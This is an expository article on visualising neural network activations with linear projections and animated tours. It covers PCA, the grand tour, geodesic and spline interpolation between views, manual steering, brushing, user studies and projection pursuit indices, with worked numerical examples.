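# Exploring neural network representations with interactive projections when there is no hypothesis to test

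## Activations as points, and what a flat view of them keeps

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. These lists are the network's internal representation of the input, and much of the research into how networks work consists of examining them. Interactive projection tools draw the lists for many inputs as a cloud of dots that an analyst can rotate. They suit the early part of an investigation, when a researcher has no particular claim to test.

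### From a layer's output to a cloud of points

A layer's activation for an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. One of the networks that Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) trained and examined in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* classifies handwritten digits. Its input is a 28 × 28 greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection, written row by row as a list of 784 numbers. The middle layers produce lists of various lengths, and the last layer, the softmax, produces ten numbers, one for each digit. The softmax takes ten raw scores y₁ to y₁₀ and replaces each yᵢ with exp(yᵢ) divided by the sum of all ten exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. The i-th result serves as the network's confidence that the image shows the i-th digit.

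Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. Similarly, the p numbers in a layer's activation fix a point in a p-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. The distance between two points is still given by Pythagoras's theorem, as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Inputs that produce nearly the same activation therefore lie close together. Stacking the activations for n inputs as rows gives a matrix X with n rows and p columns, which is all the data a projection tool needs.

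In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, researchers most often examine activations from the residual stream. This is a list of numbers, usually thousands long, that the model keeps for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Every layer adds its output to these numbers. A text of 500 tokens therefore supplies 500 rows of X at any one layer.

The meaning of a column of X depends on the layer. In the softmax layer, each column corresponds to a particular digit. In other layers, the columns are harder to interpret, and Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Projector*, identify this as the main difference from older kinds of high-dimensional data. A column in a medical table might hold a patient's age or the expression level of a gene. The individual axes of a learned representation typically have no such meaning, and finding meaningful directions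 may be the purpose of the work.

### The linear view

A screen has two dimensions, so the p numbers for each input have to become two. The simplest way is a pair of weighted sums, one for the horizontal position of the dot and one for the vertical. If the weights go into a matrix F with p rows and two columns, one multiplication produces the whole picture:

Y = XF

Here Y has n rows and two columns, which give each input a position on the screen. The matrix F is the frame, and its columns must each have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other (in symbols, FᵀF = I). *A Review of the State-of-the-Art on Tours for Dynamic Visualization* (Lee, Cook and colleagues, 2021) states this condition for all such methods. The condition makes the picture a shadow of the cloud, cast at right angles onto a flat plane. Without it, the cloud could look stretched or skewed.

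The columns of F are two directions in activation space, and together they define the plane on which the shadow falls. The rows tell the analyst how to read the picture. Row j is the spot on the screen where a step of one unit along axis j lands, and most tools draw it as a line from the centre. A long line means that the j-th number has a large influence on this view, a short one that it has little. Every dot sits at the sum of these p spots, each weighted by the corresponding number in the activation. For the softmax the weights are positive and add up to 1, so each dot is an average of the ten spots, and Li and colleagues use this to read confusion off the screen: an image that the network rates as half a 4 and half a 9 lands exactly midway between the spots for 4 and 9. (The converse fails, since some other mixture of digits may land on the same place.)

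A three-dimensional example shows how much the view depends on F. Suppose a layer produces three numbers per input and the activations form two flat groups, A and B, like two parallel slices of bread with a gap between them. The table gives the two upper corners of each slice. The lower corners are the same except that the third number is −3. In the first view, the rows of F are (0.71, 0), (0.71, 0) and (0, 1), so the horizontal position is 0.71 times the sum of the first two numbers. In the second view, the second row is (−0.71, 0) instead, so the horizontal position is 0.71 times the difference between those two numbers.

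| Corner | Activation | Position in the first view | Position in the second view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | (−1, 3, 3) | (1.41, 3) | (−2.83, 3) |
| A, right | (3, −1, 3) | (1.41, 3) | (2.83, 3) |
| B, left | (−3, 1, 3) | (−1.41, 3) | (−2.83, 3) |
| B, right | (1, −3, 3) | (−1.41, 3) | (2.83, 3) |

The first view is edge-on and shows the slices as two separate vertical strips. The second is face-on, so one slice exactly covers the other and the analyst sees a single rectangle. *Picturing high dimensions*, the opening chapter of an online textbook on these methods, gives a version with one dimension fewer, in which two clusters in the plane are projected onto a line that rotates about the centre. The projected points form two humps when both variables have a weight of 0.707, and one hump when one of the weights changes sign.

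The numbers 0.707 and 0.71 are both roundings of 1/√2, which gives the columns their unit length. Because of that length, Pythagoras applies: the squared distance between two activations equals their squared distance on the screen plus their squared distance along the directions that the view leaves out. The right-hand corners of A and B, for example, are 2.83 apart in activation space. They are also 2.83 apart in the first view, but they coincide in the second. A distance on the screen is therefore never larger than the true distance, but it can be smaller, and dots that coincide may belong to activations any distance apart. A view also keeps straight lines straight, and the midpoint between two activations appears midway between their dots.

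### The view of greatest variance

There are infinitely many frames, and the default choice is principal component analysis (PCA), which selects the view in which the dots spread out most. PCA first subtracts the mean of each column of X from that column. The matrix S = XᵀX/n then holds the variances and covariances of the columns, and the variance of the cloud along any direction f of length 1 is fᵀSf. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, and the second is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to the first. With these two as the columns of F, the picture keeps as much of the total squared distance between points as any flat view can.

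That is a sensible default, and Smilkov and colleagues recommend PCA for seeing the large-scale shape of a representation. But the directions with the most variance can miss the structure of interest. In the bread example, the eight corners have a variance of 9 along the height of the slices, 8 along their width and only 2 across the gap, because the gap is narrower than the slices. PCA therefore keeps the height and width, which gives the second view and hides the gap, the only structure in the data.

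In *Projection Pursuit*, Stuetzle took two clearly separate clusters in two dimensions, added eight columns of random noise and rotated the resulting ten-dimensional cloud into an arbitrary orientation. The clusters were not visible in any plot of one column against another, or in the view along the two largest principal components. A computer search for views with an empty centre found them at once. With real measurements, PCA may miss only part of the structure. Stuetzle also used a dataset of 200 Swiss banknotes, half of them forged, with six measurements on each. The PCA view separates genuine notes from forgeries well enough, but another view, found without using the labels, suggests that the forgeries themselves fall into two groups.

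PCA also fails on the output of the digit classifier, but for a different reason. It ranks directions by variance, and here the top directions have almost the same variance. Suppose the network is always right and fully confident, and the test set has equal numbers of every digit. Each activation is then a 1 in one column and 0 in the other nine, and the variance is exactly 0.1 along any direction whose ten weights add up to zero. There are nine perpendicular directions like this, and they tie for first place. The tenth has no variance, since the ten outputs always add up to 1. In real networks, only small irregularities break the tie. Li and colleagues report that the first two principal components of their softmax activations were not substantially better than the third. A test set with unequal numbers of each digit would produce a ranking, but it would mainly reflect which digits were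 most common.

Plotting the columns in pairs does not solve this problem. Ten columns make 45 pairs. In the ideal case, the plot for any two digits has one at (1, 0), the other at (0, 1) and the remaining eight on top of one another at (0, 0). Stuetzle remarks that 45 plots already try the patience of most observers, and a layer with 1,000 numbers would need 499,500.

In *The Grand Tour*, Asimov (1983) faced the same problem of having infinitely many planes and no reason to choose any one of them. His solution was to show a long sequence of views that, given enough time, comes as close as one likes to every possible view. An animation of a continuous sequence of linear views is called a tour, and Asimov's version is the grand tour.

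### Other ways of reducing an activation

Two popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, don't use the formula Y = XF. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) converts the distances around each point into probabilities of being neighbours, then moves the dots on the screen until their probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting network. Both produce a single nonlinear map, which often shows clusters more clearly than any linear view. However, distances in the map are unreliable, and without a frame, you can't tell which columns of X determined a dot's position.

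A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains on activations to test whether they encode one named property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher has to name the property and supply labelled examples before starting. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and each of these directions is called a feature.

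A feature is a direction in activation space, and so are the weights of a linear probe. Either can be a column of F once it is scaled to length 1. A probe's direction is learned from labels, a feature's is found by assuming sparsity, and a tour's is chosen by a person who stops the animation because something looks odd.

### Exploring and confirming

The case for looking without a hypothesis comes from statistics. In *Styles of data analysis, and their implications for statistical computing* (1980), John Tukey compared exploratory data analysis to detective work. A good detective collects many clues, some of them misleading, and Tukey likewise considered exploratory tools useful when they turn up many indications, including some that further data will not support. By that standard, false leads are a normal part of exploring, and a tool that never produced one would probably miss a lot.

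Tukey called testing a stated hypothesis confirmatory analysis, and he defined it more strictly than everyday usage does. It requires data that nobody has yet explored and an analysis that earlier work, theory or a deliberate plan has already settled. He used the term critical analysis for attaching standard errors or significance tests to an indication in whatever data are at hand. These calculations cover only the uncertainty that those data can reveal. Someone who notices a cluster of odd activations in a tour and then computes a p-value for it from the same activations has done critical analysis but has not yet confirmed the finding. Tukey conceded that the stages often overlap, pointing out that nobody could study the economics of the twentieth century without already knowing about 1929.

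Testing a hypothesis about a network and exploring it without one call for different pictures. A chart of the error rate for each digit at each epoch (one pass through the training data) shows whether the network learns some digits later than others, but only someone who already suspects this would draw it. In *John W. Tukey's Work on Interactive Graphics*, Friedman and Stuetzle quote Tukey's view that nothing is better than a picture for raising "questions you had forgotten to ask".

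Tukey also helped to build the first of the tools, PRIM-9, which he conceived in 1972 at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. It rotated data of up to nine dimensions on a screen. Asimov devised the grand tour at the same laboratory and published it in a journal in 1985. XGobi, an interactive program for statisticians, followed in the early 1990s, and *GGobi* (2003) describes its successor, which could run inside the statistical language R. In December 2016, Google released the Embedding Projector, a web application that gave machine learning a widely available tool of its own. *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, 2016) introduced it with examples from words, emails and digit images. It offered PCA, t-SNE and axes of the user's choosing, but no tour. The article by Li and colleagues, published in the online journal *Distill* in March 2020, applied the grand tour to neural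 networks and included figures that readers could steer. *dtour* (2026) presents a more recent program that combines preset paths, manual steering and random wandering in one browser window, and draws millions of points.

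## How a tour moves smoothly from one view to the next

The computer draws a tour as a rapid series of still views, each with its own frame, which together look like a rotating cloud. The eye perceives motion at about ten views a second, and the flicker disappears at 24 or more (Asimov and Buja, 1994, *The Grand Tour via Geodesic Interpolation of 2-frames*). Choosing the frames is harder. If consecutive frames differ too much, the dots jump and the viewer loses track of them, but the tour also has to move away from its starting view to show anything new.

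### The grand tour, step by step

*Grand Tour and Projection Pursuit* (Cook, Buja and colleagues, 1995) describes the simplest solution as a loop, which works as follows in two dimensions.

1. Start from any frame, F₁.
2. Pick a target plane at random. To do this, draw 2p random numbers from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and arrange them in two columns. Scale the first column to length 1, subtract from the second column whatever part of it lies along the first, and scale the second to length 1 as well. This is the Gram–Schmidt procedure, and it produces a valid frame, F₂.
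3. Find the shortest path from the current plane to the target plane.
4. Draw the views along that path in small steps.
5. On arrival, make the target the new starting point and return to step 2.

The normal distribution is the same in every direction, so every plane is equally likely to be the next target. Over a long enough run, the tour doesn't linger in any one region of the space of planes. Asimov and Buja value this because it gives the viewer a fair impression of the kinds of picture the data can produce.

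Asimov originally proposed methods without targets, which turn the whole cloud by composing small rotations. In his torus method, every pair of axes defines a rotation, and each rotation advances at its own constant rate. Rates such as the square roots of the prime numbers keep the motion from repeating. The path comes close to every view, but it spends more time in some regions than others. His random walk applies each small rotation in a randomly chosen pair of axes. It covers all regions evenly in the long run, but its path is very crooked, and Asimov warned that viewers might become disoriented. He suggested straightening the path by adding the same small rotation at every step. The animations in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* also rotate the whole cloud, starting from a random velocity.

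One advantage of using targets is that changing the rule for step 2 produces a new kind of tour. Lee and colleagues distinguish four kinds by the rule each uses.

| Tour | Where the next target comes from | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Grand | A random plane | Long and widely spread |
| Guided | A view with a higher score | Short, ending at the best view it finds |
| Little | The plot of another pair of columns | From one pair of columns to the next until it has shown them all |
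| Local | A random plane close to one fixed view | Back and forth around that view |

A little tour of a digit classifier's ten outputs joins the 45 pairwise plots into one continuous animation. A local tour shows whether a pattern remains visible when the angle changes slightly. Cook and colleagues' version of the guided tour moves to better views until no small change brings an improvement, then returns to random targets for a while before seeking better views again. Other programs also use "guided tour" to mean a path through views that someone has chosen in advance.

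### How far apart two views are

Steps 3 and 4 require measuring the distance between two planes. This takes two angles, called the principal angles, whereas one angle is enough for two lines. The first is the smallest angle between any line through the origin in one plane and any such line in the other. The second is the angle between two other lines, one in each plane, that are perpendicular to the lines that form the first angle.

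In three dimensions, the first principal angle is always zero because two planes through the origin share a line. Moving from one plane to the other is a rotation about that line, like a door swinging on its hinge. In four or more dimensions, the planes may meet only at the origin, and both angles can reach 90°.

The product F₁ᵀF₂ contains everything needed to calculate them. It is a 2 × 2 matrix, and its singular value decomposition writes it as UΣVᵀ. Here U and V are 2 × 2 matrices that rotate or reflect, and Σ has the singular values σ₀ and σ₁ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The singular values are the cosines of the principal angles, so

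τ₀ = arccos σ₀,  τ₁ = arccos σ₁,  d = √(τ₀² + τ₁²)

With the angles in radians, d is the geodesic distance, meaning the length of the shortest path between the planes. (Asimov's original paper used the larger angle alone.)

The same decomposition supplies the path. The columns g₀ and g₁ of F₁U are the directions in the starting plane that belong to the two angles, and the columns h₀ and h₁ of F₂V are their partners in the target plane. The shortest path turns each g towards its partner at a steady rate. After a fraction t of the journey,

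gᵢ(t) = [sin((1 − t)τᵢ) gᵢ + sin(tτᵢ) hᵢ] / sin τᵢ

A direction with τᵢ = 0 stays fixed. Multiplying the matrix with columns g₀(t) and g₁(t) by Uᵀ gives the frame to draw. At t = 0 this frame equals F₁, so the picture doesn't jump when the movement begins.

The whole path between two frames lies within the space spanned by their four columns. Batsaikhan, Cook and Laa (2023) use this fact in *Frame to frame interpolation for high-dimensional data visualisation using the woylier package*. They rewrite both frames in terms of four perpendicular directions, find the path there and convert the result back. Moving between two views of a layer with 4,000 numbers is therefore no more complicated than moving between two views of data with four columns.

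### A move through four dimensions

Suppose a layer produces four numbers, and the tour moves from the plot of axes 1 and 2 to the plot of axes 3 and 4. The rows of F₁ are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0), and those of F₂ are (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each column of F₁ is perpendicular to each column of F₂, so F₁ᵀF₂ is all zeros. Both singular values are therefore 0, and both principal angles are 90°, or 1.571 radians. The distance is √(1.571² + 1.571²), about 2.22, the largest possible between two planes.

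The path turns axis 1 towards axis 3 and axis 2 towards axis 4. Halfway, each has turned by 45°, and the rows of the frame are (0.71, 0), (0, 0.71), (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71). A dot's horizontal position is then 0.71 times the sum of its first and third numbers, and its vertical position is 0.71 times the sum of its second and fourth. The table shows the position of the activation (1, 2, 3, 4) along the whole path.

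| Fraction of the journey | Turn | Weight of axes 1 and 2 | Weight of axes 3 and 4 | Position on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1/4 | 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.38 | (2.07, 3.38) |
| 1/2 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | (2.83, 4.24) |
| 3/4 | 67.5° | 0.38 | 0.92 | (3.15, 4.46) |
| 1 | 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | (3.00, 4.00) |

At one radian per second and 24 views per second, the move takes about 53 views. Programs adjust the number of steps to the distance so that the tour keeps the same speed throughout. Moves this long are typical for wide layers, because the principal angles between two random planes in 1,000 dimensions are usually within a few degrees of 90°.

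In the example, every line in the first plane is at 90° to every line in the second, so a path that turns axis 1 towards axis 4 and axis 2 towards axis 3 is just as short. It also ends at the plane of axes 3 and 4, but the final plot is the mirror image of the intended one.

### Reaching a plane or a particular picture

In general, the shortest path between planes ends with the frame F₂VUᵀ. This frame defines the same plane as F₂ but may turn or flip the picture on the screen, which doesn't make clusters harder to see. Lee and colleagues see an advantage in this path because it never spins the picture within its own plane, so the view stays steady.

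The orientation matters more when a user wants to return to a saved view. Asimov and Buja point out that the user may not recognise the view if it comes back at a different angle. A plot of two columns may also appear with slanted axes. Some scores for rating views depend on the orientation too. One that Batsaikhan and colleagues tested fell from 1.00 to 0.26 when they rotated the same picture by 60°.

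Asimov and Buja therefore worked out the shortest path between two frames rather than two planes. Batsaikhan and colleagues instead use a chain of five rotations. Each rotation turns one pair of the four directions by the angle that makes one entry of the target frame zero, until the target becomes the starting frame. Reversing the chain, with each angle divided into equal steps, leads from the starting frame to the exact target. They still prefer the shortest path between planes for most purposes, because it avoids the spin. The R package tourr, which Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2026) maintain, also still uses geodesic interpolation.

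### How dtour joins its views

In the program dtour, by contrast, the stops are known in advance. It opens with a large scatter plot surrounded by small previews, one for each preset view, or keyframe. Clicking a preview moves the large plot to that view. A circular slider moves the plot forwards or backwards around a closed loop through all the keyframes. The user can also leave the loop to drag the axes, start a grand tour, or draw a line around a group of dots and follow the group from view to view.

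Geodesic paths would give this loop a corner at every keyframe, because each leg takes the shortest route to the next keyframe regardless of the leg after it. *dtour* reports that the change of direction is visibly abrupt, and the viewer would see it on every lap. The program therefore joins the keyframes with a Catmull–Rom spline, a curve that passes exactly through each keyframe without an abrupt change of direction. To get from keyframe P₁ to P₂, the spline also uses the keyframes before and after them, P₀ and P₃. It blends the four matrices entry by entry, with weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 halfway along the leg.

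Blending frames entry by entry can shrink or skew the picture. In the four-dimensional example, the plain average of F₁ and F₂ has rows (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Its columns have length 0.71 instead of 1, so the cloud would shrink to 71% of its size and then grow back. The columns may also stop being perpendicular, which skews the picture. For example, if one keyframe has principal component 1 across the screen and 2 up it, and the next has component 2 across and 3 up, the columns of their average are at 60° to each other. An analyst could mistake either effect for something in the data. dtour removes both by applying Gram–Schmidt to every blended frame.

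That still leaves the speed uneven. A quarter of the way through the plain average in the four-dimensional example, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which corresponds to a turn of 18.4°. The second quarter adds another 26.6°, so the cloud would speed up in the middle of each leg and slow down near the keyframes. dtour corrects this with arc-length pacing. It samples eight points inside each leg, adds up the distances d between neighbouring samples and stores the running total in a table. When the slider is 30% of the way round, the program looks up where 30% of the total distance lies and shows that view. (Lekschas (2026), in *Say 👋 to dtour*, describes the paths as geodesic, but in the paper the geodesic distance only sets the pace.)

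On a MacBook with an Apple M1 Max chip, dtour draws about 60 views a second for up to 5 million points, 40 for 10 million and 25 for 20 million. These figures cover only the number of points, but the work also grows with the number of dimensions. Each view of n points with p columns requires 2np multiplications. For 5 million points, that is 100 million multiplications with ten columns and 40 billion with 4,000. With 4,000 columns, the matrix X alone would take up 80 gigabytes at four bytes per number. One of the paper's examples first reduces its data to eight principal components. Researchers with millions of activations from a language model would probably have to do something similar, and the tour can't show anything that this reduction discards.

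### What motion adds to still pictures

In the four-dimensional move, each dot starts at the position given by its first two numbers. Its initial velocity is proportional to its third and fourth numbers, because the view is turning toward those two dimensions. A moving dot therefore shows four numbers, two through its position and two through its speed and direction, while a still picture shows only the first two.

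The parallel slices of bread from the previous section show how motion can reveal structure that a still picture hides. In the face-on view, slice A covers slice B exactly. As the view starts to turn towards the edge-on one, every dot in A moves right at the same speed and every dot in B moves left. This opposing motion is present from the start, but a visible gap between the slices opens only after about 63°. After 10°, the slices have shifted apart by only 0.49 and each is still 5.6 wide, so a still picture would look like a single block.

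Motion also helps a viewer tell true neighbours from dots that coincide by accident. Distances on the screen never exceed true distances, so activations that are close together stay close on the screen throughout the tour, and dots that drift apart were never true neighbours. Laa notes in *Introduction to tourr* that motion can also reveal outliers, because they move on different paths from the other points. Because the dots move continuously, a viewer can follow one without finding it again in each new picture.

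It is less clear whether people learn more from an animation than from small multiples, which are still pictures arranged in a grid. Li and colleagues found no consensus in the research literature except in particular settings, such as drawings of networks that change over time. They also mention the concern that the animated and still versions in such comparisons don't always have the same content. They chose animation because a tour has a continuous range of views to show and an analyst who drags an axis needs to see the picture respond.

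The dtour paper describes how grids and animations place different demands on attention. A grid lets the viewer compare views at a glance, but the eye has to jump between pictures, and the grid becomes unwieldy as their number grows. An animation keeps everything in one place but shows only one view at a time, so the viewer has to compare views from memory. Cook and colleagues saw signs of this problem in the 1990s. People using their guided tour kept wanting to go back to earlier views, so the program let them do so by clicking on small saved pictures. The ring of previews in dtour meets the same need. Neither observation comes from a controlled experiment, and the dtour paper supports its design with worked examples. For now, the case for combining moving and still views rests mainly on the geometry and on what users have asked for.

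## How the analyst or a score chooses the next view

A grand tour chooses its target views at random. An analyst who notices something odd may wait a long time to see it again, and when the data has many dimensions, an interesting view may never appear. Most programs therefore let the analyst steer by hand, and some can search for views that score highly on a numerical measure.

### Dragging an axis

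Most tools draw each row of the frame F as a line from the centre of the screen. A program can let the analyst drag the end of each line. Dragging changes a single row of F, after which the columns are usually no longer perpendicular or of length 1. Laa, Aumann and colleagues (2022), in *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours*, set the row to the cursor's position and then restore both properties with Gram–Schmidt.

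Suppose a layer produces three numbers, and the view plots axes 1 and 2. The rows of F are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the third handle is at the centre. The analyst drags it to (0.5, 0), which changes the first column to (1, 0, 0.5). Dividing that column by its length, √1.25 ≈ 1.118, gives (0.894, 0, 0.447). The second column stays the same. The third handle therefore ends up at about (0.447, 0), slightly short of the cursor, and the first handle moves from (1, 0) to (0.894, 0). The cloud has turned by 26.6° about the vertical axis.

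If the analyst instead drags the third handle diagonally to (0.5, 0.5), it lands at (0.447, 0.365), and the first handle tilts down to (0.894, −0.183). Gram–Schmidt keeps the direction of the first column and makes the second perpendicular to it. In practice, the program follows the cursor in small steps, so the gap between cursor and handle is hard to notice. If the cursor stays at (0.5, 0) and the program repeats the repair, the handle's horizontal coordinate rises to 0.488 and then to 0.497. Laa and colleagues also give variants that put the handle exactly on the chosen spot if it is no more than one unit from the centre.

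Dragging is most useful for finding out which columns a pattern depends on. Moving a handle to the centre removes its column from the view, and if a gap between two clusters then closes, the gap depended on that column. With ten softmax outputs, the analyst can also compare three classes by dragging their handles to the corners of a triangle and the other seven to the centre. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* finds its views of easily confused classes by dragging handles.

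Laa and colleagues add a second control, the slice, which shows only the points within a distance h of the viewing plane. They used it to compare two classifiers of penguin species, each trained on four body measurements. In a thin slice through the middle of the data, the regions the classifiers assigned to different species overlapped on screen. Rotating bill depth into the view removed most of the overlap and showed where the classifiers' boundaries differed. But slices need a lot of data. If points fill a ball of radius R evenly and h is half of R, the slice contains 44% of them in four dimensions, 1.6% in ten and practically none in 64, according to the paper's formula.

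### Dragging a group of points

Axis handles also stop working as the number of dimensions grows. Each column of F has length 1, so the squared lengths of all the handles add up to 2, and a typical handle has length √(2/p). If one unit is 400 pixels on the screen, a typical handle is 179 pixels long with 10 dimensions, 71 pixels with 64, and 9 pixels with 4,000. The handles then overlap at the centre. Even if the analyst could pick one out, it would control a single number that probably has no meaning on its own.

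The developer of ndisp, a University of Victoria student project that builds on the article by Li and colleagues, ran into this problem early. The handles became awkward not far above ten dimensions and unusable on a layer with 64. The developer replaced them with a handle that the user creates by selecting some points. Dragging it moves the centroid (average position) of those points.

Let u be the unit vector pointing from the mean of all the data toward the centroid of the group. To move u by an amount δ on the screen, the program replaces F with F + uδᵀ and applies Gram–Schmidt. If u is axis j, the addition changes only row j of F, so dragging an axis is a special case.

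In the example of the two parallel slices of bread, the centroid of slice A is (1, 1, 0), which is 1.41 from the overall mean. In the face-on view, it sits at the centre of the screen, on top of B's centroid. If the analyst has marked A in some other view and drags its centroid 0.71 to the right, A's centroid lands at 0.63 and B's moves to −0.63. Without knowing anything about the individual axes, the analyst can drag further to reach the edge-on view, where the centroids are as far apart as they can be and the gap is plainly visible.

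The method uses only the group's average, so it doesn't help with a group that has the same centre as the rest but differs in spread or shape. It can also mislead, because with thousands of dimensions and a small group, even randomly selected points may separate from the others when the analyst drags them.

### Selecting and colouring points

Brushing means selecting points, for example with a lasso, and giving them a colour that they keep in every view. Combined with dragging, it can show what distinguishes a group. One example in *dtour* uses measurements of nine proteins in each of 346,000 immune cells. The analyst selects the regulatory T cells, which restrain immune responses, and drags the handle for a protein called ICOS. The selected cells separate into a group with a lot of ICOS and a group with little, a distinction that earlier research had linked to tumours.

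A lasso works on the screen, so it also picks up dots that merely coincide in the current view.

ndisp has two colouring tools that work in activation space instead. They apply to convolutional layers, which are common in image networks and produce a grid with a list of numbers at each position. Every position in the grid is then a point in activation space, and the analyst can see its colour both in the cloud and in the grid, next to the original image.

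With the "hyperbrush", the user picks a colour and clicks on a position in the grid. The paint spreads to all positions whose activations lie within a certain distance of the clicked position's activation, even if they are on the opposite side of the image. With "rgb-projection", the user picks two positions, whose activations a and b define a line. The program projects all the other activations onto the direction b − a and colours each position red according to how its projection compares with the others. The user picks two more pairs for green and blue, so the colours show three directions at once.

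The tools make different assumptions about how a network stores information. The hyperbrush suits a layer in which a meaning corresponds to a region of activation space, and rgb-projection suits one in which it corresponds to a direction. The developer considers the hyperbrush more flexible and rgb-projection harder to fool oneself with, because it colours the whole grid by one rule. He also wondered whether his clearer pictures came from better tools or from wishful thinking. (On a maze-solving network, the colourings failed to show a representation of the goal that other researchers had already located.)

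### What user studies have found

There is little evidence that people see more when they can steer the view. Before ndisp, its developer and two fellow students tried a ten-dimensional tour with untrained users. They reported that people found it intuitive and could pick out patterns, although few realised that the object had ten dimensions. University policy prevented them from keeping any data, so nobody can check their report.

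Spyrison, Cook and Marriott (2023), in *A Study on a User-Controlled Radial Tour for Variable Importance*, tested a simplified manual control in an experiment. In a radial tour, the user picks an axis, and the animation stretches it to full length, shrinks it to zero and returns it to its starting length, all without changing its direction. The researchers compared this with static plots of pairs of principal components and a 15-second clip of a grand tour. They recruited 108 people online, all with at least an undergraduate degree. Each person completed two trials with each of the three displays, for a total of 648 trials.

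The data had either four dimensions and three clusters or six dimensions and four clusters. Two clusters stood out by colour and shape, and participants had to tick every variable that contributed more than an even share to separating those two. Each ticked variable scored the squared difference between its actual share and the even share, negative if the actual share was smaller. If one of four variables accounts for the whole separation, ticking it scores (1 − 0.25)², or 0.56, and ticking any other scores −0.06.

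In the simplest condition, the estimated average score with principal components was 0.10. The average was 0.14 higher with the radial tour (standard error 0.04) and 0.06 higher with the grand tour, though chance could explain the grand tour's difference. Of the 108 participants, 84 answered a follow-up survey, and they preferred the radial tour to both alternatives.

The advantage fell to just 0.02 when the separation was spread unevenly over two variables. Spyrison and colleagues suspect that their starting view gave too little weight to the variable with the smaller share. The scoring rule may also be partly responsible. The two variables hold about 63% and 37% of the separation, so even a perfect answer in four dimensions scores only about 0.16, which leaves little room for one display to outscore another.

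*A Study on the Benefit of a User-Controlled Radial Tour*, a thesis chapter on the same experiment, reports that the type of display alone accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. It also reports that the animations were prepared in advance at five views per second, about half the rate at which the eye starts to perceive motion. Users chose which axis moved but couldn't drag it freely.

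The experiment therefore supports user control only for explaining a separation that is already visible in colour. Finding an unmarked cluster in a layer with hundreds of dimensions is a different task. The closest earlier study that Spyrison and colleagues mention asked people to detect clusters in six-dimensional grand tours, but it had 15 participants and compared flat and stereoscopic displays. People were more accurate with the stereoscopic display but much slower.

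### Searching for a view with a high score

An analyst can try only a small number of views by hand. Projection pursuit gives the search to a computer. A projection index is a function f that turns a view Y = XF into a single number, and projection pursuit looks for the frame that makes this number as large as possible:

maximise f(XF), subject to FᵀF = I

According to *Projection Pursuit*, Kruskal suggested the idea and Friedman and Tukey were the first to implement it. PCA is the special case where the index f is the variance of the dots, and linear algebra gives the best view directly. With most other indices, the computer has to search for it.

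Kurtosis is a simple example for a single direction. If x is the position of an input along that direction and μ is the average position, then

kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])²

where E means the average over all inputs. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If half the inputs sit at −1 and half at +1, both averages are 1 and so is the kurtosis, which is the lowest possible value. Real clusters have some width, so their kurtosis is somewhat higher. A few inputs far from the rest push it well above 3, because the fourth power magnifies large distances. Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta (2021), in *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data*, give the usual rule of thumb, which is to minimise kurtosis to find clusters of roughly equal size and maximise it to find outliers.

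This index finds the gap that PCA hides in the bread example. If points fill both slices evenly, the kurtosis is 1.8 along the height and the width, and 1 across the gap. It doesn't matter that the gap is narrow, because dividing by the squared variance removes the scale.

A basic search starts from a random frame, tries frames close to it and moves to one whenever it improves the index. The search gradually narrows the range of frames it tries and stops when it finds nothing better. In a guided tour, the analyst watches this search. *Hole or grain?* (2020) describes the benefit as seeing the interesting views in the context of the full distribution.

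The search can stop at a local optimum, a view that scores higher than all its neighbours but isn't the best overall. Zhang, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Squintability and Other Metrics for Assessing Projection Pursuit Indexes*, show a case with three clusters in two dimensions where the index has three separate peaks. The usual remedy is to start again from several random frames. Local optima may also be interesting themselves, since data can contain more than one pattern. *Projection Pursuit* describes a way to find the next pattern. Once a view shows clusters, the analyst splits the data into those clusters and searches again within each.

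Some patterns are hard to find because they are visible only from very close to the right angle. RANDU, an old and faulty random-number generator, is a well-known case. Plotted in threes, its numbers fall on a small set of parallel planes, but from almost any direction they look like an even cloud. Tukey and Tukey called the range of angles within which a pattern is visible its squint angle. Zhang and colleagues turn the idea into a measure of the index. If r₀ is the starting distance from the best view and g(r) is the value of the index at distance r, then

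squintability = [g(r₀/2) − g(r₀)] / [g(0) − g(r₀)]

Squintability is the share of the total improvement in the index that the search has gained by the time it is halfway to the best view. An index that rises steadily has a squintability of 0.5. With RANDU the value would be close to zero, so the search would have nothing to guide it until it was close to the best view. In experiments with four to 12 dimensions, Zhang and colleagues found that searches succeeded more often when squintability was higher, while the smoothness of the index had no significant effect. Their search method tries many frames at once, which gives it more chances to land near a narrow peak.

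An index for a guided tour also has to suit the viewer. *Using tours to visually investigate properties of new projection pursuit indexes* (2019) lists speed as a requirement, so that the analyst can watch the search in real time. The index's value should also stay the same when the picture is rotated, which was not true of Friedman and Tukey's original index.

### What each index finds interesting

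Many indices measure how far a view departs from a bell-shaped cloud. *Projection Pursuit* gives two reasons. If the whole dataset is bell-shaped, its means and covariances describe it completely, so there is nothing more to find. Also, most views of high-dimensional data look roughly bell-shaped, so one that doesn't is unusual. Programs normally sphere the data first (rescale it so that the variance is 1 in every direction). Otherwise, the index might respond mainly to spread, as PCA does.

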